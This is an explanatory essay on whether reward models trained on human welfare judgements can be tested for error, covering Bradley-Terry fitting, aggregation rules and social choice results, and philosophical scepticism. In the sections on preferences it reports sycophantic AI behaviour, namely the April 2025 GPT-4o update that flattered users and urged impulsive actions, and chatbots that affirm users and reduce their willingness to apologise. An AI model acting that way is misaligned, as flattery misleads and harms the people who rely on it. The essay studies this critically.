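# Can reward models of human welfare judgements be tested for error?

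## Reward models, welfare judgements and the question of error

A reward model is a learned function that scores an outcome or an answer. Its developers train it on human judgements, aiming for it to give higher scores to whatever people judged better. AI companies use reward models to turn a language model, a program that continues text, into an assistant such as ChatGPT. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how it draws on economics, philosophy and optimal control. RLHF is not limited to text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to work from 2017, in which Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short stretches of behaviour in Atari games and simulated robots, and trained reward models on the answers.

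Some of the judgements that go into reward models are about how good or bad something is for a person. People disagree about that, often for decent reasons, so it is not obvious what it would mean for the resulting scores to be wrong.

### From comparisons to scores

People are bad at scoring a paragraph but much better at saying which of two they prefer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives this as the reason for building RLHF on comparisons. The raters, the people whose judgements train or test a reward model, therefore mostly make pairwise comparisons, choosing the better of two answers to the same prompt. Lambert's example in *Lecture 2* is a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air scatters short wavelengths more than long ones. The other vaguely mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff".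 The rater picks the first. Some developers collect finer grades. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, used an eight-point scale in early work. But almost everyone reduces these grades to a chosen and a rejected answer before training, according to Lambert's *Lecture 8*.

Two scores then have to become a prediction about the rater's choice. The standard formula for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each item $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$, and the probability that a rater prefers $i$ to $j$ is $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing $p_i=e^{r_i}$ lets the score $r_i$ be any number at all, which suits a neural network, and gives

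$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

If answer A scores 3.2 and answer B scores 2.2, the difference is 1, and the model predicts a 73% chance that A is preferred, because $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 1/1.37 \approx 0.73$. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

To train the model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a final layer that outputs one number at the end of an answer. They score both answers in a pair with it and compute a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. With a score difference of 1, the penalty is about 0.31 if the rater chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if the rater chose the other one. An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the penalty, and the process repeats with further pairs.

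The formula's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction the same. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and a high score can show that an outcome ranks above others but not that it is good for anyone. This is harmless in a chatbot but awkward in a theory of welfare.

The size of a difference is also easy to misread. It tracks how consistently people choose one answer over another, and reading it as how much better that answer is requires a further assumption. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the average penalty is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by about 1. If all 100 choose A, the penalty keeps falling however large the difference grows, even if every rater thinks A is only slightly better. Meta tried to account for strength of preference in Llama 2 by adding a term to the penalty that required a wider margin for strongly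 preferred answers, but dropped it in Llama 3 because the gains faded at scale. The formula also treats 73 of 100 people choosing A the same as one person choosing A 73% of the time. Handling that distinction falls to the aggregation rule, which turns different people's judgements into one label, score or ranking. Lambert calls Bradley-Terry a useful approximation, "not a law of nature", which seems right.

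A bare number also doesn't explain the judgement behind it. Partly for that reason, according to *CDRRM* (2026), the field has been moving towards generative reward models, which write out a critique or chain of reasoning as part of the evaluation.

### What developers do with the scores

The main use is reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the loop in plain terms: give the language model a prompt, let it write responses, rate them by the reward signals, and update the model so that highly rated responses become more likely and poorly rated ones less so. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. In symbols, they maximise

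$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the assistant in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two have come apart, and $\beta$ sets how much that distance costs.

Rejection sampling is simpler. The assistant writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and developers keep the highest-scoring ones as examples for further training. In both uses, the scores shape what the assistant later tells people, so faults in the scores carry over into its answers.

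### Training data and held-out data

A reward model's agreement with its own training data is weak evidence that it will judge new pairs correctly, because a large network can memorise which answer won in each pair. Lambert notes that developers typically make only one pass through the data to limit this kind of overfitting. They also hold out some of the judgements from training and use them only for testing. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the item that the raters preferred. Random guessing would score about 50%.

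A held-out test can catch memorisation but not a mistake that the raters share. If most of them overrate confident answers, the training and test data will both contain that mistake, and a model that has learned it will score better on the test. Good held-out accuracy means that the model predicts similar judgements from similar people about similar material. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since the quality of the assistant that training produces is a separate matter.

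### One message, four judgements

Take a man who has lost his job because he kept missing deadlines. A friend writes to him that the firm was cutting posts at random and that his work had nothing to do with it. The message is comforting and false. There are at least four things one could ask about it:

- Would he rather receive this message or a gentle but accurate one? His answer is a preference.
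- Does he like the message, enough to press a thumbs-up button under it? That is an approval rating.
- Is the message good for him? An answer to this, from him or anyone else, is a welfare judgement.
- Was the friend wrong to send it? That calls for a moral verdict.

He may well prefer the message and approve of it tonight, but whether it is good for him depends partly on what happens next. It may turn out to have been good for him if he sleeps better and finds work where deadlines hardly matter, but probably not if he loses his next job in the same way.

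The answer also depends on what welfare is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the term for what is ultimately good for a person, as distinct from what is morally good, and divides theories of it into three families. On a hedonist theory, the message is good for him if it leaves him with a better balance of pleasure over pain. On a desire theory, it matters what he wants, and he may want to know why he lost his job. On an objective list theory, certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. If knowing the truth about one's own life is on the list, the message leaves him worse off in that respect even if he never finds out.

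The moral verdict can differ from the welfare judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, Anthropic grants that many people accept white lies that make others feel good, but asks Claude not to tell them. In its example, which is close to the one above, someone's pet has died of a preventable illness, and the owner asks whether they could have done anything differently. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to claim that nothing could have been done. Claude might instead point out that hindsight gives a clarity nobody had at the time, and that the owner's grief reflects how much they cared. A comparison between a kind lie and a cold truth can therefore leave out the best answer, and a reward model learns only from the comparisons people have collected.

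Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make similar distinctions in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They separate welfare preferences (about one's own good) from all-things-considered preferences (which take in morality and other people), and both from elicited preferences (whatever a given training method collects). In their example, users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can produce copyrighted short stories. The users' combined answers may be a fair guide to their immediate welfare, but are a poor guide to whether anyone should build the chatbot.

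### How far evidence about preferences carries over

Most reward models learn preference or approval, and very few learn from welfare judgements as such. One early exception is *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). Paid workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant each would be for the person in it. In one pair, someone goes on a first date and their mother insists on texts throughout; in the worse version, she insists on coming along. The models learned from 13,738 development examples to give each scenario a single score. The test set had 4,808 examples, and a harder test set had another 4,272.

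This work is about as close as the older literature gets to a reward model of welfare, though it still falls some way short. Workers ranked scenarios by pleasantness, which is the hedonist's idea of welfare, from the viewpoint of a typical American. A second group re-ranked the scenarios so that the researchers could discard sets with substantial disagreement. This makes the dataset cleaner, but it removes the disputed cases, where the question of error is hardest.

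For everything else, welfare has to be inferred from preferences, and economists have argued for decades about when that inference is justified. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, reject the idea that welfare is simply getting what one prefers, because people with false beliefs may prefer what is worse for them. They argue instead that preferences are reliable indicators of what is good for people when those people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replied that this does not yet fully solve the problem. Somebody also still has to show that the conditions hold in the case at hand. The man with the comforting message is concerned with his own interests, but he is not a good judge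 of what will serve them because the message has misinformed him.

Something like this happens with real chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people on sycophantic answers, which affirm whatever the user did. In one, participants read an invented dispute and an AI's reply to it. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. In both, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, but the answers made them less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% in the invented disputes and 10% in the real ones. The experiments measured approval and intentions. It is plausible to infer that sycophantic answers make users' own lives worse, but the experiments did not measure this, and an apology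 might mostly benefit the other party.

OpenAI encountered this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o after adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users had seemed to like it in tests before launch. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started, and later judged that the ratings, combined with other changes, had probably amplified this behaviour.

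Reward models of welfare judgements share mainly technical features with preference models. The formula, the risk of memorisation and the logic of a held-out test are the same whatever question the raters answer. But a model's accuracy at predicting preferences is not direct evidence about welfare unless something like Hausman and McPherson's conditions holds.

### Error or rationalisation

Developers train on preferences largely where they have no correct answers to train on. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert contrasts the question of which of two poems about a goldfish is better, which has no clear right answer, with the question of who is president of the United States, which does. Welfare judgements resemble both. People talk as if someone could be mistaken about what is good for a person, and the man with the missed deadlines seems to be an example, but nobody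 has a set of correct answers to check such judgements against.

Suppose a reward model trained on welfare judgements predicts new ones well. It may have learned something about what is good for people. Or it may have rationalised its data, meaning that it has produced an account that fits the verdicts already given but does not capture what produced them or what makes them correct. Can any test distinguish these two cases?

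The literature is not even agreed on whether rationalising is what reward models do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* sets RLHF apart from methods that aim to rationalise observed behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues group it with exactly those methods, because it too assumes that people roughly maximise some reward and then looks for a reward function that explains their choices. On the narrow point of how the fitting works, the second description seems closer. But "rationalisation" covers at least three different worries:

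- A function may be so flexible that it could have reproduced any choices whatever, in which case its fit to the actual ones is no achievement.
- An observer may attribute to people a set of values on which their mistaken choices look sound, for instance by concluding that the man did not mind losing his job.
- A person or a model may reach a verdict first and produce the reasons for it afterwards.

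## How many people's judgements become one score

Suppose 100 raters consider the man who lost his job and rank three messages by how good each would be for him. Message A is the comforting falsehood, B is a gentle and accurate account, and C is a blunt one. Fifty-one raters put comfort first and rank A over B over C. The other 49 think misleading him is the worst option, so they rank B over C over A. A reward model gives each message one score, so its developers must turn the 100 rankings into three scores.

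### Filtering, voting and averaging

The most cautious aggregation rule keeps only the items on which raters agree, which is roughly what Hendrycks and colleagues did with their pleasantness rankings. All 100 raters put B over C, so the rule keeps that comparison, but it discards both comparisons involving A. The model will still give A a score by extrapolating from other messages, and a held-out test on data filtered the same way will never check that score.

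Majority labels keep every comparison but record only the winner. If A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, and B beats C by 100 to 0, the labels give the order A, B, C without showing that A's wins were narrow and B's was unanimous. Majority preferences can also form a cycle, which no set of scores can match. If a third of raters rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A.

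Mean ratings reflect how strongly people feel. Say the 51 give A, B and C ratings of 7, 6 and 1 out of 7, while the 49 give them 1, 7 and 6. B then wins by a mean of 6.49 to A's 4.06. But if the 51 give 7, 4 and 1 and the 49 give 3, 5 and 4, A wins by 5.04 to 4.49, even though everyone ranks the three options in the same order as before. However, people use rating scales differently, and one person's 5 may be another's 7. *PEBS* (2026) warns that a model trained on such ratings without regard to who gave them fits an average rater who matches no actual rater.

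How much does the choice of rule matter in practice? Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, compared five rules on the same ratings. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI answers on gender-related topics, with about three raters per answer. The raters gave differing scores in 85% of cases, though a gap of one point on the five-point scale was enough to count. The researchers then trained language models directly on the toxicity ratings, without a separate reward model, and measured how far the toxicity of the models' output fell:

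| Rule | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Mean rating | 0.229 |
| Majority label | 0.158 |
| First rater only | 0.146 |
| Only items with full agreement | 0.039 |

Part of the gap may come from the amount of data, since requiring full agreement discards most of it. The amount of data can't explain the whole gap, because averaging leaves at most one label per answer and did nearly as well as keeping every label. The experiment used ratings of answers rather than welfare judgements, and low toxicity is only one aim. It shows that the rule for combining ratings changes what a model learns, but it can't show which rule combines people's judgements correctly.

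### Pooling every comparison

RLHF developers usually put all the comparisons into one dataset, ignore who made them, and fit a single Bradley-Terry model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when people disagree, this model ranks items by their average win rate against all the others, provided that developers pick pairs uniformly at random, have unlimited data, and let each item's score take any value. Voting theorists call this ranking rule the Borda count, which orders candidates by their average position in voters' rankings.

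The reason is visible in the fitting procedure. When the penalty is as low as it can go, the following holds for every item $i$:

$$\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}=\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the share of raters who prefer $i$ to $j$. The left side is the total wins the model predicts for $i$, and the right side is the total wins $i$ actually has. An item with a higher score has a larger left side, so it also has a larger right side, and the scores therefore rank items by their average win rates.

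In the example, B wins 49% of its comparisons with A and 100% of those with C, an average of 74.5%. A wins 51% of both, and averages 51%. C averages 24.5%. So the pooled model puts B first, even though a majority prefers A to B. Solving the equations gives B a score about 0.71 above A's, and A a score about 0.80 above C's, which leads to these predictions:

| Comparison | Raters who agree | Model's prediction |
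|---|---|---|
| A over B | 51% | 33% |
| A over C | 51% | 69% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model matches each message's total number of wins but predicts the wrong share of wins in every comparison, so it is poorly calibrated. Careless rating can't explain these errors, because everyone in the example is perfectly consistent. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that a Bradley-Terry model may describe each individual's choices and still fail to describe the population's.

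The pooled order also depends on which other messages are in the data. If C is removed, A comes first by 51 to 49. A also comes first if C stays and a slightly worse copy of A is added, which every rater places just below the original. A then wins 51% of its comparisons with B, 51% with C and 100% with the copy, an average of 67.3%. B wins 49% against A, 49% against the copy and 100% against C, an average of 66%, so A overtakes B although no rater has changed their mind about either. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists such clone effects among the known weaknesses of the Borda count. They matter for language models because these models tend to produce clusters of similar answers (Freedman, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, 2026).

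Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 51 pretend to rank A over C over B, the averages become 51% for A, 50% for C and 49% for B, so their favourite, A, wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count creates this incentive to misreport.

### An error by one rule, correct by another

Whether the pooled model is wrong about A and B depends on what its scores should represent. If they should follow the majority's ranking, the model is wrong, and more data of the same kind won't correct it. If they should follow average rank, the model is right. If they should follow mean ratings, the model is right on the first set of ratings above and wrong on the second, and the comparisons are consistent with both sets.

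Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always rank items correctly by their average utility (a number for how much people value each one) from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, if it lacks information about what makes people differ. However, the ranking from pooled comparisons does match the ranking by average utility if individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every item.

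Their example of the opposite case is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Pooling teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and harms poorer students a great deal. This invented case shows why pooling is a worrying default for welfare, where a few people may have far more at stake than the rest. The researchers also warn that a rule that gives full weight to extreme ratings can end up serving whoever has the most extreme preferences.

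In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the pooled model as fitted to a "mythical user" and work out how far real users' average utility can fall below the best achievable. They assume that users have utilities between 0 and 1 and make noisy choices, with a parameter $\beta$ setting how closely the choices follow the utilities. At $\beta=5$, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. Even so, if each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average. For large $\beta$, the Borda count's guarantee is at most about half that of the best method. Once developers add the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, RLHF's worst case gets exponentially worse as $\beta$ grows. These are all worst cases, and the loss may be much smaller in typical populations.

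Pooling can also combine answers to different questions. In an Anthropic dataset that Siththaranjan and colleagues used, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness alone scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness alone and 25% for the model trained on the pooled judgements. Welfare judgements carry the same risk if some raters are thinking of the man's mood this evening and others of his career.

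Hardly any rule for combining judgements would justify a ranking that contradicts every rater. Pooling avoids such rankings when each answer's score can be set freely, as in the example, where B stays above C. But a real reward model computes its scores from features of the text, so it can't set each one freely. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the score is a weighted sum of features, Bradley-Terry fitting and a broad family of similar methods can rank two answers against a unanimous view. In the paper's construction, everybody slightly prefers one of two nearly identical answers. Disputes over other, very different answers dominate the fit, and the weights that suit those disputes put the near-identical pair in the wrong order.

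More flexible models don't necessarily fix this. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, found that the failure can persist with polynomials of any fixed degree and with simple neural networks of limited size. For weighted sums, they could restore respect for unanimity, but only in an idealised setting where the comparisons spread evenly over all directions in the feature space and the two answers in every comparison are the same distance apart. Majorities could still lose in that setting. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a different fitting method that respects both unanimity and majorities.

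*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does follow majorities if only one person labels each comparison. But a single label doesn't show how divided raters are, and a rater picked at random from the 100 would rank B above A 49% of the time.

### One model per person

Developers can also predict each person's judgement first and then combine the predictions, using a rule they have chosen openly. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to small groups of people in the United Kingdom. Participants wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted 16 statements that might win the group's agreement. A reward model used each participant's written opinion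 to predict how far they would agree with each draft. The system then combined the predictions for each draft and selected the one with the best total.

To combine them, it used a social welfare function, a rule that turns individual levels of welfare (in this case, of agreement) into one number for the group:

$$W_\alpha=\left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha}+u_2^{1-\alpha}+\dots+u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

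Here $u_i$ is person $i$'s level and $\alpha$ sets how heavily the function penalises inequality. At $\alpha=0$ the function is the ordinary mean. At $\alpha=1$ the formula is replaced by the $n$th root of the product of all the levels. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the lowest level counts. In the second set of ratings above, A has the higher mean (5.04 to 4.49), but B has the higher minimum (4 to 3).

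More than 70% of the time, participants preferred the selected statements to those of a model that had only received instructions. They preferred the best of the system's statements to the best opinion from another group member 65% of the time. When the researchers secretly left out someone's opinion, that person's agreement with the statement fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale, so the system was responding to individuals and not just writing well. These results measure agreement, which is closer to approval than to welfare.

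In a further experiment, though, Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the welfare functions. Statements chosen using the mean already raised agreement among the strongest dissenters, so using the minimum could add little. On about half of the questions, the group had no real split. The method also assumes that one person's level of agreement can be compared with another's. The training comparisons can't establish this, because each one compares two statements for the same person.

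*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes a successor that keeps the basic design but also revises its statements in response to participants' criticisms. The study's 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators.

Freedman replaces the welfare function with a vote. Her system learns a few shared scoring functions and describes each person by the weights they put on them, so adding someone new takes only a handful of comparisons. Each person's model then ranks the candidate answers, and a voting rule combines the rankings to pick a winner. She tried four voting rules on three questions, using simulated jurors whose values she had set by hand to resemble those of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The four rules picked the same winner in seven of nine cases when all jurors came from one century, but on only one of the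 three questions when the juries were mixed. Simulated jurors can't show how often the rules would disagree with real people's judgements as input, but the choice of rule plausibly matters more when people disagree more, which may partly explain why it mattered so little in the British groups.

### When several answers are acceptable

Rankings and pairwise comparisons force raters to pick one answer over another even when they would be happy with either. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked raters whether each answer was acceptable. Their final dataset covers 20 Malaysians from a range of ethnic and regional backgrounds and 107 prompts on contested local matters such as language, religion and work. Each prompt came with three AI-written answers, and three participants judged each answer.

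On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by a majority of the raters. Picking a single winner discards the other accepted answers. For example, one prompt was about using Malay in a private company. All three raters accepted an answer with pragmatic workplace advice, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and business norms.

This is a small study, and its 79% figure may owe more to lenient raters than to any underlying agreement between cultural viewpoints. The raters accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If each acceptance were independent and had that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have two or more answers accepted by a majority. Only 21.5% of prompts had more than one answer that all three raters accepted. On 41% of prompts, answers tied for first place, so the choice of winner was partly arbitrary.

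The study does show that a forced choice hides ties, because a rater who finds two answers equally good for someone cannot say so in a pairwise comparison. But Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model. A reward model scores every answer and could in principle give two acceptable ones nearly the same high score. The other acceptable answer is lost when developers keep only the top-scoring one or train the assistant towards it.

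### Whether there should be one score

The main argument for one score is that a system must choose. The friend can send only one message, and an assistant can give only one reply at a time. If a method produces a set of acceptable answers, the system still has to pick one, and a jury of individual models has to settle disagreements by a vote that some members lose. Pooling also has the advantage of working when each rater has made only one comparison and nobody has recorded who they were.

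The Borda count also has an advantage, because it favours options that most people find acceptable. All 100 raters rank B first or second, whereas 49 of them rank A last. A single choice can even win support from people who had no part in the training. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment by Koster and colleagues in which players of a small economic game voted on ways of redistributing money. An AI system trained to maximise simulated votes found a policy that won majorities among new players.

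A better rule would have faults too. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's impossibility theorem to RLHF. With three or more options, no method of turning every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet three conditions: respecting unanimity, ranking each pair without regard to the other options, and not giving one person all the power. Pooling fails the second condition, as the copy of A showed. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues for a rule that may choose between answers at random, with odds set so that no other answer would beat the lottery on average. This rule doesn't avoid the difficulty either. In the example, it would still send A every time because A wins both of its head-to-head contests.

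One argument against a single score is that an assistant usually talks to one person at a time, so although it must choose on each occasion, it doesn't have to make the same choice for everyone. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) finds that general reward models are mediocre at predicting what suits a particular user. Six of the models it tested scored between 49% and 75%, depending on the topic. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) propose a way to fit a population's overall preference better, but they concede that the assumption that anyone needs to aggregate may be flawed, and suggest adapting models to individuals or communities instead.

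This seems the stronger side of the argument for preferences. If 51 people want comfort and 49 want the truth, an assistant can often give each person what they want. It is weaker for welfare judgements, at least when the raters are judging someone else's life. If all 100 are judging what is good for the same man, giving each rater a personal verdict does not help him. His own view might deserve extra weight, but that is also difficult to build into a rule. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* also cites a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen. It implies that if a rule accepts any set of preferences and always follows unanimous ones, it can guarantee at most one person the final say over their own affairs.

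According to Ge and colleagues, statistical fitting suits people making noisy estimates of a shared truth, while voting theory suits people whose values legitimately differ. If there is a fact about which message is best for the man, either the 51 or the 49 are wrong, and the point of combining their judgements is to find out which. If there is no such fact, the 49 are a minority whose values the score should represent fairly.

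## What a reward model's error would be measured against

If either the 51 or the 49 are wrong about the man's messages, there must be something for them to be wrong about. The same goes for a reward model's scores, which one could check against any of four standards:

- The next label is whatever the next rater chooses. Held-out tests measure agreement with labels like this.
- The population's verdict is what results from combining everyone's judgements by a stated aggregation rule, such as a majority vote.
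- Informed judgement is what people would conclude if they knew the relevant facts and had thought carefully.
- Welfare itself is what is actually good or bad for the person, whatever anyone thinks.

Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, imagines someone who longs for a slice of cherry pie but doesn't know they have developed a severe allergy to cherries. Suppose 100 raters read about a woman in this position and judge whether the pie or a slice of lemon tart would be better for her. The description mentions that her lips swelled the last time she ate cherries. Eighty raters overlook this and choose the pie because she wants it so badly. The other 20 choose the tart.

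A reward model trained on many such cases scores the pie about 1.39 higher, which means it predicts that 80% of raters will choose it. It gets the next label right four times in five, which is the best any model can do without information about the individual rater. It also matches the population's majority vote. But if nearly all the raters would switch to the tart once someone pointed out the swelling, the model is wrong by the standard of informed judgement. If the pie would put the woman in hospital, the model is also wrong about her welfare. A model that scored the tart higher would then be right about her welfare but would agree with only 20% of the labels in a held-out test.

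The description mentioned the swelling, and the model learned to give it no weight. If the description had left it out, the raters' judgement would have been reasonable even though it turned out badly, and it would be harsh to call the model faulty for reproducing that judgement.

It is easy to mistake one standard for another. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute discusses researchers who use the Moral Machine experiment, a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare, as a benchmark for ethical behaviour. It is a sociological fact if most people prefer to spare more lives, but matching that preference doesn't make a car's decision right. *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2025) goes further. It argues that a benchmark for ethics is impossible, and that attempts to build one assume without warrant that there are objective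 moral facts. It recommends that researchers talk about values instead and specify whose they mean. That may be good advice about moral dilemmas, but it seems too strong for the pie example. If someone has a severe allergic reaction to the pie when they could have had the tart, few people would say that whether this is bad for them depends on whose values we adopt.

### What the raters are there for

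The right standard depends partly on the job developers give their raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three such jobs.

Developers may use raters to judge cases as the developers would if they had time. The developers' answers are then the correct ones, and they can overrule any rater who disagrees. For example, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away applicants for rating work who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

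Raters may instead provide evidence. If the evidence is about a fact, such as whether the pie is bad for the woman, the standard is welfare itself, and a few allergy specialists may give better evidence than a large crowd. If it is about what the community thinks, the standard is the population's verdict, and the raters should be representative of that population.

Raters may instead have the authority to decide how the system should behave. On this view, they act as a "mini-legislature", and their decision counts because of whom they represent, whether or not it matches some independent truth.

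These jobs need different checks. Agreement between raters is a good sign if they are all trying to detect the same fact, but if they are meant to represent a divided public, selecting raters who agree removes the disagreement that developers recruited them to supply. Coyne finds that many instructions leave it unclear which job raters have. A rater told to ensure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or her own opinion, and the dataset may mix all three.

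A rater's judgement about a stranger's welfare is most naturally treated as evidence about a fact. Raters judging their own lives might reasonably claim some authority as well. But raters' judgements are evidence about welfare only if they are connected to it, and a sceptic may doubt that anyone could ever check whether they are.

### The sceptical argument

The sceptic's case has three premises and a conclusion:

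1. Testing a model for error requires a standard independent of what the model learned from.
2. Human judgement is our only access to welfare.
3. The model learned from human judgement.
4. So no test can show that the model is wrong about welfare.

In *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1998) makes a similar argument about philosophers' intuitions, their immediate verdicts on imagined cases. He points out that a prediction is convincing only as far as we trust both the observations behind it and the theory's account of the pattern in them. A held-out test checks only whether a reward model has captured the pattern in the raters' judgements, not whether those judgements are correct.

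Irikefe sets out the rest of the argument in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*. When Galileo's critics asked whether the mountains he saw on the Moon were artefacts of his telescope, the proper response was to point it at something of known size and shape. Cummins thought that intuitions could be checked this way only with a complete theory of their subject, and that anyone with such a theory would no longer need the intuitions. Likewise, developers with a complete theory of welfare could check their raters against it but would no longer need them.

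Finding a contradiction in a reward model's rankings doesn't require an independent standard. Suppose the model ranks the pie above the tart, but reverses the order when someone rewords the description without changing the facts. At least one of these rankings is wrong, whatever welfare turns out to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a similar account of justification, in which we test each belief against the others and revise them until they support one another.

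Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the idea to raters. They draw on decades of research showing that people often answer survey questions without having an opinion, or make one up on the spot. In a classic 1964 study, respondents who answered the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two datasets where people rated AI output. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These raters judged harm rather than how good something is for a particular person, but raters of welfare could easily have the same problem.

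The sceptic can reply that a contradiction shows there is an error but not where it is. The 18.6% figure shows that the choice of raters matters, but it doesn't show that the remaining raters were right. People can also be consistently wrong. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may pass every consistency check while answering a different question from the one the developers intended. And when two values conflict, choosing between them seems to require a further standard. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) raises this problem for any system that is supposed to learn its ultimate values. This is a good reply, but it gives up the sceptic's original conclusion, because it accepts that some tests can show that a model is wrong about welfare. The sceptic's remaining claim is that no test can expose a model whose errors are consistent.

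**Does it matter that human judgement is our only access to welfare?** We have access to the physical world only through perception, yet people still discover that they need glasses. Irikefe points out that eye specialists use their own eyes to test a patient's sight, and someone else would have to test theirs in turn. If Cummins's demand for an independent check were fair, it would rule out eyesight as evidence.

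One judgement can similarly correct another. The judgement that a severe allergic reaction is bad for the woman counts against the judgement that the pie is good for her, and people are much more confident in the first. People's later reports and behaviour may provide further checks.

Sight and touch, however, are separate senses, so each can check the other. The philosopher Brian Weatherson doubted that intuitions divide in the same useful way. Irikefe answers that touch would need certifying too. Welfare judgements do divide to some extent, since people judge their own lives and other people's, before and after the event, in general and in particular cases. But all of these judgements could share a bias. If a society overrates status, its members may overrate it in their own lives, in their friends' lives and in retrospect. The sceptic can add that measurements also depend on judgement,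 since somebody has to decide that what they measure matters to welfare.

A reward model may not have to repeat the mistaken judgements it learned from. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what human evaluators believe about an AI system's behaviour in order to interpret their feedback better. The same idea would help with the pie. A rater who thinks the pie is safe and chooses it shows that she cares about the woman's enjoyment, not that she thinks allergic reactions are good for people. A model that separated raters' beliefs from their values could learn from 80 mistaken choices and still recommend the tart.

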